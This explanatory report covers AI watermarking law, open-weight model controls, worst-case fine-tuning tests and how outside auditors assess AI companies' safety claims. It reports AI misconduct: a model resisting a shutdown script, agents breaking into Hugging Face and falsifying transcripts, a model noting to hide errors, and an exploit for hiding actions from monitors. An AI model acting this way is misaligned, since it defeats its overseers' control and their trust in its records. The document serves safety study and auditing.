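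By November, Anthropic also listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. Sonnet 5 now showed a 47-point shift in much the same pattern as Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed little. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. However, an open-weight model with no watermark shifted by 59 points in the same test, so only Anthropic's detector could confirm that Fable's answers are marked.

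Access to a detector would not be enough to confirm Anthropic's assurance that the mark doesn't identify users. A company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches its mark, without hiding any message in the text. An auditor would have to examine how the company creates and assigns its keys.

### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark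 ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The Act lets providers choose the technique. A voluntary Code of Practice from the European Commission's AI Office accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to provide detection. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Code requires marks on text longer than 200 tokens, and providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove them.

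Desmarais reports that the Act's criteria have no measurable thresholds. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of marked passages and the independent test of SynthID found 39%, but the law doesn't specify whether either rate is enough. It is also unclear how companies will make their marks interoperable. Each company that watermarks text uses its own keys and there is no shared detector, so someone with a suspect text would have to check with each company separately.

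*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes a certificate before a system goes on sale, signed reports from the detector, and recalibration once the system is in use. The paper accepts that no watermark can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. A useful certificate would therefore have to state the text lengths, kinds of text and amounts of editing for which its detection rates hold.

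## Controls for models whose weights are published

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out its watermark, and most of the developer's other controls don't apply to them. A copy comes with only the controls built into its weights and the terms of its licence. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta publish weights anyway, so that others can run and adapt their models.

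### What survives a download

| Control | What happens to it after download |
|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | They stay on the developer's servers. Whoever runs the copy can add new ones or do without |
| Logs, monitoring and account bans | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close |
| Repairs and recall | A corrected version helps only the people who install it |
| Trained refusals | They work until someone trains them away |
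| Knowledge missing from the training data | It stays missing until someone teaches it to the model or puts it in the prompt |
| Licence terms | The developer can sue people who break them, if it can find them |

A model can behave very differently without its filters. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. The model tried in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company that builds a service on downloaded weights has to supply its own filters, as DeepSeek advised in a 2025 paper quoted by tech360.tv.

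A model can't be recalled once its weights are published, because nobody can collect all the copies. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The official version was eventually taken down, but the model still circulates widely.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). That is nearly true of refusals, but too strong for missing knowledge, which took far more training to restore in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers are also working on methods to make refusals and unlearning harder to undo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls these methods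 promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

Licences do little to stop criminals. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify a model and use it commercially. Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts some commercial uses, but someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaking it.

### Testing the worst version someone could make

Tests of the released version of an open-weight model can badly understate its danger, because someone who wants to misuse it can modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. On one test about creating biological threats, the model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%.

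OpenAI first chose to imitate a technically skilled team of attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to collect specialised training data but not to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such a team could train the model to stop refusing unsafe requests and to be better at dangerous work. OpenAI did both to the larger of its two gpt-oss models, using its own best training methods and concentrating on biology and cybersecurity. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability.

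The researchers then compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold. They also compared it with three open-weight models that a malicious user could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, some existing open-weight model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public.

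Further training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and many of its failures came from poor use of time and tools. On simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

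OpenAI's test also checked one of the earlier controls. The company had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related datasets. The reduction evidently had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without it.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but they don't establish an upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped team might get more out of the model. Training methods will also improve while the weights stay available. The comparison with other open-weight models tends to overstate the relative risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. Some of the differences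 were also too small to distinguish from chance.

### When every step is small

Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense, because publishing a weaker model gives a misuser little that is new. But small increases can add up. If developers accept any release that scores up to four points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases could raise the best score by 40 points. Each developer could still truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the added, or marginal, risk.

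DeepSeek combined the two in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. It will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model with mediocre average scores could still be among the most dangerous in one field.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
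| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of "red lines" (unacceptable risks), measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

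The boundary of L1 moves whenever any company publishes a stronger model. If a competitor released the weights of a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without the red-line analysis. The L3 condition is absolute, but it relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how large the safety margin was.

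DeepSeek's tests without guardrails are also less demanding than OpenAI's. DeepSeek turns off the filters on its servers for these tests, which should reveal problems that a test of the public chatbot would miss. But refusals trained into the weights would still lower the score unless DeepSeek also trained them away, as someone misusing the model could.

### Releasing in stages

Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer can hold off until it has learned more about the model. It might first offer the model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can then let a few outside testers retrain the model on computers it controls, and publish the weights only if those tests go well.

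Customers of the hosted service will find jailbreaks and uses the developer didn't expect, but they usually can't retrain the model, so months without serious incidents don't show that the weights are safe to publish. The outside testers can retrain it, but they are few and have limited time. Sending the weights to testers' own computers would be easier, but a single leak would amount to a public release.

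Release stages matter only if passing one doesn't automatically lead to the next. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that under DeepSeek's new policy, approval to offer a model online doesn't authorise the company to publish its weights. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

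Some developers already limit their models' abilities. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Such a reduction needs its own worst-case test, because further training might restore the lost abilities. The developer should also withhold anything that would spare an attacker that training. OpenAI, for instance, did not publish the weights of the altered models from its gpt-oss study.

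### What open-weight developers disclose

Few developers publish enough evidence for a reader to judge an open-weight release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they had proposed for such models. One family met all four, and most met none. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, as reported in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

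The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the details. The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, mentioned no safety testing before release. Hashim said it would be "extremely irresponsible" if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, though he thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He also noted that outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had run the tests and kept the results private.

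The policy of December 2026 should make that easier to find out. Future DeepSeek model cards, the documents published with each model, must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. The teams that test models must be independent of those that manage releases. The ethics committee will have at least seven members and may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. These remain promises until DeepSeek releases a model under the policy. The company's intentions have also changed quickly. In July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even its most powerful models would be open (aif.ru's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*).

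Industry-wide counts cannot show how careful a particular company is. Someone choosing between models from Meta, Mistral, Xiaomi or DeepSeek has to check the documents for each release. Useful documentation would answer these questions:

- Did the developer test the weights without filters, and after training away the refusals?
- Did it try to improve the model's dangerous skills, and with what budget?
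- Which open and closed models did it compare the results with?
- Did it test the same file that it published?

A refusal rate alone is not enough to answer any of these questions. Independent tests can provide some of the missing information. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

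### How long closed models stay ahead

The benefit of restricting a closed model depends partly on how soon people can download an equally capable one. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report put open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, at about a tenth of the cost, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in their reputation.

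If the same lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between November 2026 and February 2027. Nobody could enforce restrictions like Astra's on a downloaded copy. The lag differs between skills, so a general estimate can't settle whether open-weight models will match Astra's hacking by then. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, says its open-weight model trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

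A lag of a few months can still give defenders time to use a restricted model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an equivalent. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for every possible threat in that time.

### The dispute over publishing

Critics of open weights argue that a company should not take an irreversible step when it can't predict the consequences. Hashim expects that some model will eventually cross a dangerous threshold, and wants developers to discover this before they publish the model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, focuses on China. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight systems and describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to US national security.

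Supporters reply that defenders need these models too. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents that month, the guardrails on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

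The example shows that restrictions on closed models can harm defenders, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Hugging Face needed a model good enough to analyse an attack, and such a model may be much less capable than one that would be dangerous to publish. Giving vetted defenders better access to closed models could also have solved its problem, though they would then depend on a few companies' approval.

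That dependence is a large part of the case for open weights. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, warned in BNN Bloomberg's *How DeepSeek and Open Source models are shaking up AI* (2025) that providers of closed AI could keep the economic benefits and crowd out other developers. With downloaded weights, a hospital can process confidential records on its own computers, and a researcher can study a model without asking permission. But users of open weights still rely on a few developers for new models. DeepSeek's policy could leave them with older or weaker ones.

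Supporters and critics of publishing weights could agree on many releases. The critics' objection is weak if worst-case tests show that a model adds little to what people can already do and remains far below a dangerous threshold. But if the tests show that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, arguments about research and competition don't reduce that danger. Cases between these two are harder because the decision depends on how much people trust the tests.

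### What an auditor can see

An auditor has better access to a published model than to almost any closed one. They can run it without filters, retrain it and repeat the developer's tests without anyone's permission. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so that readers know which version a finding describes. The developer cannot change a copy that the auditor has already downloaded.

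Published weights contain no record of the documents used to train the model. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open software, counts an AI model as truly open only if it comes with detailed information about its training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, developers do not commonly publish their data and training code.

An auditor can't establish from weights alone whether a developer deliberately trained a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, says that it trained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it did not intentionally include such answers in the last phase of pretraining. If an auditor found that V3 sometimes writes like an OpenAI model, the copying could have been accidental or deliberate,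 and only the training records could show which.

How people use the copies is even harder to study. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because it runs the model itself. Nobody has comparable records for a model on private computers, and download counts don't show what people do with it. The small number of documented cases of serious harm from open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists provenance and forensics among the available safeguards. These methods can help trace a modified copy to the original model, but only after someone has found the copy or its output.

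An auditor also gains full access only when the weights are published, too late for a bad finding to stop the release. To influence the release decision, auditors need permission to retrain the model beforehand, which the developer can refuse just as it could for a closed model. The version they test early may also differ from the published one. OpenAI ran its worst-case study on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss that it considered similar in ability to the finished model. An auditor who tested such a checkpoint would have to repeat the most important tests on the published weights to confirm that the results still hold.

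## The evidence and access an outside auditor needs

Companies make different claims about their controls, and the evidence that would settle one claim may be useless for another. An auditor should therefore start with a single claim and work out what evidence and access are needed to check it.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company says that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. An auditor could check this in seven steps:

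1. Fix the claim. "Monitors" and "all" are too vague to test, so the auditor and the company might agree on this wording: "In October, the monitoring system scored every command that any coding agent ran on the company's network."
2. List the evidence that could refute it. A single command without a score would be enough. So would a machine that runs agents but doesn't report to the monitor.
3. Obtain access. The auditor needs the monitor's code and scores, a separate record of what the machines ran, permission to run test agents, and time with the engineers.
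4. Test. A program can match every command in the machines' records to a score. The auditor can also have a test agent run harmless commands in ways designed to escape the monitor.
5. Record the assumptions. The auditor may have to assume that the list of machines is complete, or that the code in the repository is the code that ran.
6. Report. The auditor sets out the claim, the access, the tests, the assumptions and the result. If important evidence was missing, the right result may be "could not tell".
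7. State when the finding expires. It might lapse after six months, or as soon as the company changes the monitor or adopts a new kind of agent.

The auditor should write the list in step 2 before seeing any evidence, to avoid the temptation to check whatever the company finds easy to provide. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating an approach the company has already picked. They also want auditors to judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

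METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions. Someone with only a public account could not have looked for either flaw, because the system monitors agents inside OpenAI.

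The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time they published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Someone would have to repeat the attacks to find out whether the repaired version withstands them.

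### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Assessors often describe their access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

With black-box access, an assessor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, but can't see the computation in between. This can still be far better than a public account, because the company can offer a version with refusals and classifiers turned off. METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, since it reached every version of the model through an API.

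Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a possible next token, and it can reveal behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Suppose a model has to choose one of four actions and has a 0.1% chance of choosing to delete a log. A tester who sees only its choices needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that choice at least once, while a tester with log-probabilities can get the 0.1% figure from a single query. This doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it chooses, because the probability then depends on what it happens to write.

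White-box access lets an assessor inspect everything in the model, including its activations and its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output. The assessor can also fine-tune the model to see whether supposedly missing knowledge quickly returns, and search the activations for signs that the model recognises a test, even if its output doesn't mention one. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let the assessor run some of these analyses through a restricted interface.

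Each higher level of access exposes more of the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that someone who can fine-tune the model and study its classifiers learns how to defeat those classifiers. They think companies can manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, rooms where auditors read documents on site, and records of every file an auditor opens. Cryptographic tools might eventually allow deeper access with less exposure.

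### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Seeing inside a model is of limited use to an assessor who doesn't know how the company trained it or has only a few days. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as separate parts of access. Information includes the training data, the settings of the live product, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor with a month can write tests for that model, fix any faulty ones and rerun them, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

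Charnock and colleagues combine the degrees of model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable | Closest term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
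| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate, so the matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect the standards may change. On this reading, a company that says its access follows "best practice" may be offering the lowest of the three levels.

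Real arrangements don't always fit one row. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, but OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risk management and supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Model access, information and time are worth asking about separately, because a company can provide much more of one than another.

### Four levels of assurance

An assessor could inspect every weight of a model and still not know whether customers use that model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit as a whole can support. These are separate from the similarly named access levels, so AL3 access to a single model would not amount to an AAL-3 audit of a company.

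At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. They could find an error in a test the company ran, but they would probably not notice if the company had given them an unusually well-behaved checkpoint.

At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They might discover, for example, that server records contradict what a manager told them. A company that falsified its records consistently could still fool them.

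At the two highest levels, auditors make progressively fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. They can rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4. Ruling out deception is much harder than finding mistakes, because the auditors have to know that nothing is missing. A company that wanted to hide some unmonitored agents could leave the machines running them off the list it gives auditors and delete the records. To find those machines, the auditors would need evidence the company doesn't control, perhaps from the hardware itself.

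Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of settings, periodic deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident.

A January 2026 paper placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. It recommended that level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

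Access has improved since then. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in received raw transcripts, and the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitors worked with internal code for three weeks. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company with resources that, according to ITPro, include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. AAL-2 requires this kind of non-public evidence.

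Each arrangement covers a narrow question, so none has the breadth AAL-2 requires. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. These projects probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

They do not change the verdict on AAL-3 and AAL-4. OpenAI still chooses much of the evidence, and the assessors have few ways to find out what it left out. The Hugging Face investigators could match messages to transcripts to test whether their records were nearly complete, but only for one incident over a limited period. Nobody has published a comparable check for a whole company.

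### Auditing the wrong thing

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from examining one part of a company and treating it as the whole. The most worrying case is an audit that covers the best-behaved product but misses the systems the company uses internally.

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10 million tasks a month and does something seriously harmful in one of every million. The company's engineers also use agents with fewer restrictions for 100,000 tasks, and these agents do something seriously harmful in one of every thousand.

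| | Tasks | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Internal agents | 100,000 | 100 |

An audit of the chatbot would cover 99% of the company's tasks but miss 91% of the harmful actions, even if its findings about the chatbot were correct. The harm from each action may also differ, since an internal agent may have access to the company's code and weights and a chatbot does not.

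The break-in at Hugging Face came from internal systems of this kind. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that a company uses internally for months before release could also set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with its successor's training, and no test in the last week before release would prevent either.

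Abstraction errors can involve more than the choice of model. Brundage and colleagues say that risk comes from the combination of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. A model and its filters might pass every test while the weights are stored on a server that thieves can reach. A monitor might correctly raise an alarm but have no effect because of how people respond, as happened in June 2026 when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test run did not need to stop.

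To avoid these errors, the auditor, not the company, should choose which systems to examine, and should include research systems and unfinished models. If time is short, the least restricted system with the widest access is usually a better choice than the most popular one. An auditor who can examine only the public product can still do useful work if the report's title and conclusion are about that product, not the company's safety in general.

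### Safety cases and Apollo's four claims

Audit findings are most useful when it is clear what conclusion they support. In a safety case, a developer states an overall conclusion, such as "this model is safe enough for our engineers to use", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Critics can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and other hazardous installations. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

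Apollo Research is now assessing claims of this kind at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The assessment covers four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
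- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

#### What training rewarded

For the claim about training, Apollo is to receive relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning, including the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo could, for example, search the records for attempts in which a model disabled a check and compare their rewards with those of honest attempts at the same task. If the attempts that disabled a check reliably earned lower rewards, that would support the claim. In an article proposing that outsiders routinely assess training runs, Apollo Research says they should also look at how the developer responded to warning signs.

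Some existing evidence makes it harder to accept the claim that training did not reward subversion of safety controls without a close look at the rewards. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to hide errors. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. Neither result shows that training rewarded subversion of safety controls.

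The main gap in Apollo's access concerns how much training it can examine. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the audit. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

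Complete records of one training stage are not enough for an auditor, because later training can undo what earlier training achieved. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment from the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo. Researchers took a model trained against covert behaviour and trained it further for performance alone, and its covert actions increased again.

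#### What strong tests bring out

Apollo Research already has some evidence for the claim about testing. Its *Scheming research* page lists a 9 July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

This result is relative, so it would look the same if all the models shared a serious fault. Within days, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows how much can go wrong outside the range of a careful set of tests. It doesn't prove Apollo's assessment wrong, because breaking into a company to learn how a scorer works differs from the behaviour Apollo was testing for.

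Testers can also miss behaviour that is there. In another experiment that The Decoder describes, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later training suppressed the goal but did not fully erase it, and adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. A tester who had not thought of those prompts could have concluded that the training had worked. The problem is worse when a model recognises that it is being tested. Transluce, another of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, is examining the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, which may help show how far to trust a test that finds no problems.

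#### What happened during internal use

The claim about internal use is the easiest to refute, because one confirmed attempt would be enough. Whether one has already occurred depends on the claim's wording. The July agents falsified entries in some of their own transcripts, which looks like subversion of a control. But they were taking a capability test, so OpenAI could reasonably say that this was not internal use. The claim also needs to state which models and what period it covers, so that Apollo can tell which records to examine.

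Monitoring records would be the main support for the claim. If a monitor covers everything and catches 80% of attempts, it has a 20% chance of missing a single attempt but only a 4% chance of missing both of two independent attempts. Months without an alarm would then be good evidence that a model hasn't repeatedly tried to subvert its controls, though a single attempt could still have gone unnoticed.

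The calculation fails if some actions never reach the monitor. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and an agent that used it would have raised no alarm, however accurate the monitor was. Apollo would need to know whether anyone used that exploit before OpenAI fixed it, and whether there are records from outside the monitoring system to check.

#### Whether the reasoning would be detectable

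Researchers can test whether people could detect subversive reasoning by instructing a model to sabotage a task and counting how often monitors flag its chain of thought. A high catch rate across many tasks supports the claim that people could detect it. But a model that follows an instruction to misbehave has little reason to avoid writing about it, unless the testers also tell it to hide. Researchers have few examples of a capable model subverting its controls unprompted, so they can't be sure that its reasoning would look like the reasoning in these tests.

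A model's written reasoning may also become harder to understand. The Decoder reports that models in the 2025 study consistently used odd, opaque terms in their reasoning, including "illusions". A monitor may not flag a plan it cannot interpret. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes this problem worse.

The other three claims depend partly on this one. Apollo would use the models' reasoning to find attempts at subversion in the training records, interpret test results and search transcripts of internal use. OpenAI acknowledged in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the results of the joint study relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything revealing, the evidence for all four claims weakens. An auditor can reduce this dependence by also searching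 for subversive actions, such as changes to a log, which can be detected without knowing what the model was thinking.

Even if all four claims hold, a safety case would need a fifth claim, that somebody would act in time. An auditor could test this with an unannounced drill in which a harmless agent imitates a subversion attempt and the auditor times how long the company takes to stop it.

### Which evidence is available for each control

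Few companies publish enough for readers to assess a full safety case, so most people have to judge controls one at a time. For each of five common controls, the table shows what anyone can check, what can be checked only with the company's cooperation, and what remains uncertain even then.

| Control | What a user can check | What needs company access | What no current method settles |
|---|---|---|---|
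| Data filters | Whether the model can answer questions on the excluded subject | The filter's code and error rates, samples of the retained documents, a checkpoint from before refusal training | Whether the company left a source out of all its records |
| Refusal training | How often the product refuses harmful and harmless requests, including in long conversations | Replies with the filters off, earlier checkpoints, records of what the graders saw and rewarded | Whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
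| Capability tests | How the public product scores on published benchmarks | Versions without refusals or classifiers, the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune | The most that a better-equipped team could get out of the model, and how much real harm a given score implies |
| Classifiers | Whether known jailbreaks get through today, and which harmless requests the service blocks | Thresholds, version history, logs, and a list of the products and traffic covered | How many harmful conversations the classifiers miss in real use |
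| Agent permissions | What an agent can read, change and connect to in the user's own account | Network rules, credentials and logs for internal agents, and permission to attack the sandbox and monitors | Whether an agent could escape through a flaw that nobody has found yet |

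## Assessors inside AI companies, and the laws on audits

Much of the evidence an auditor needs exists only inside the company being audited. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises, on terms negotiated separately with each one. Five of those terms largely determine how far a reader can rely on the assessors' report: what the assessors can see, how long they have, who pays them, whether they need permission to publish, and what the company can remove.

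### What outsiders had before

In 2025 and early 2026, outside assessors mostly tested a model shortly before its release, sometimes for less than a week. SecureBio later had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. A tester who spends two of those days getting the test harness to work and one rerunning faulty tasks has one day left to follow up a surprising result.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates, which let them compare versions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and let the testers use their own methods. But the testers could examine only the models, and could not see how OpenAI had trained them or how its staff used them.

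Other assessors worked mainly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is based on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor can find a weak argument this way, but will probably not discover a problem that the company's staff left out of the documents.

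The investigators of the Hugging Face breach got further because they worked on site with raw transcripts. They initially had two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and two more visits brought the total to six days. For three people, that is less than four person-weeks of work. The later projects are much larger. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating took about 27 person-weeks, and Apollo's project at OpenAI will take about 100 if all six people work on it full time.

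### METR at Anthropic

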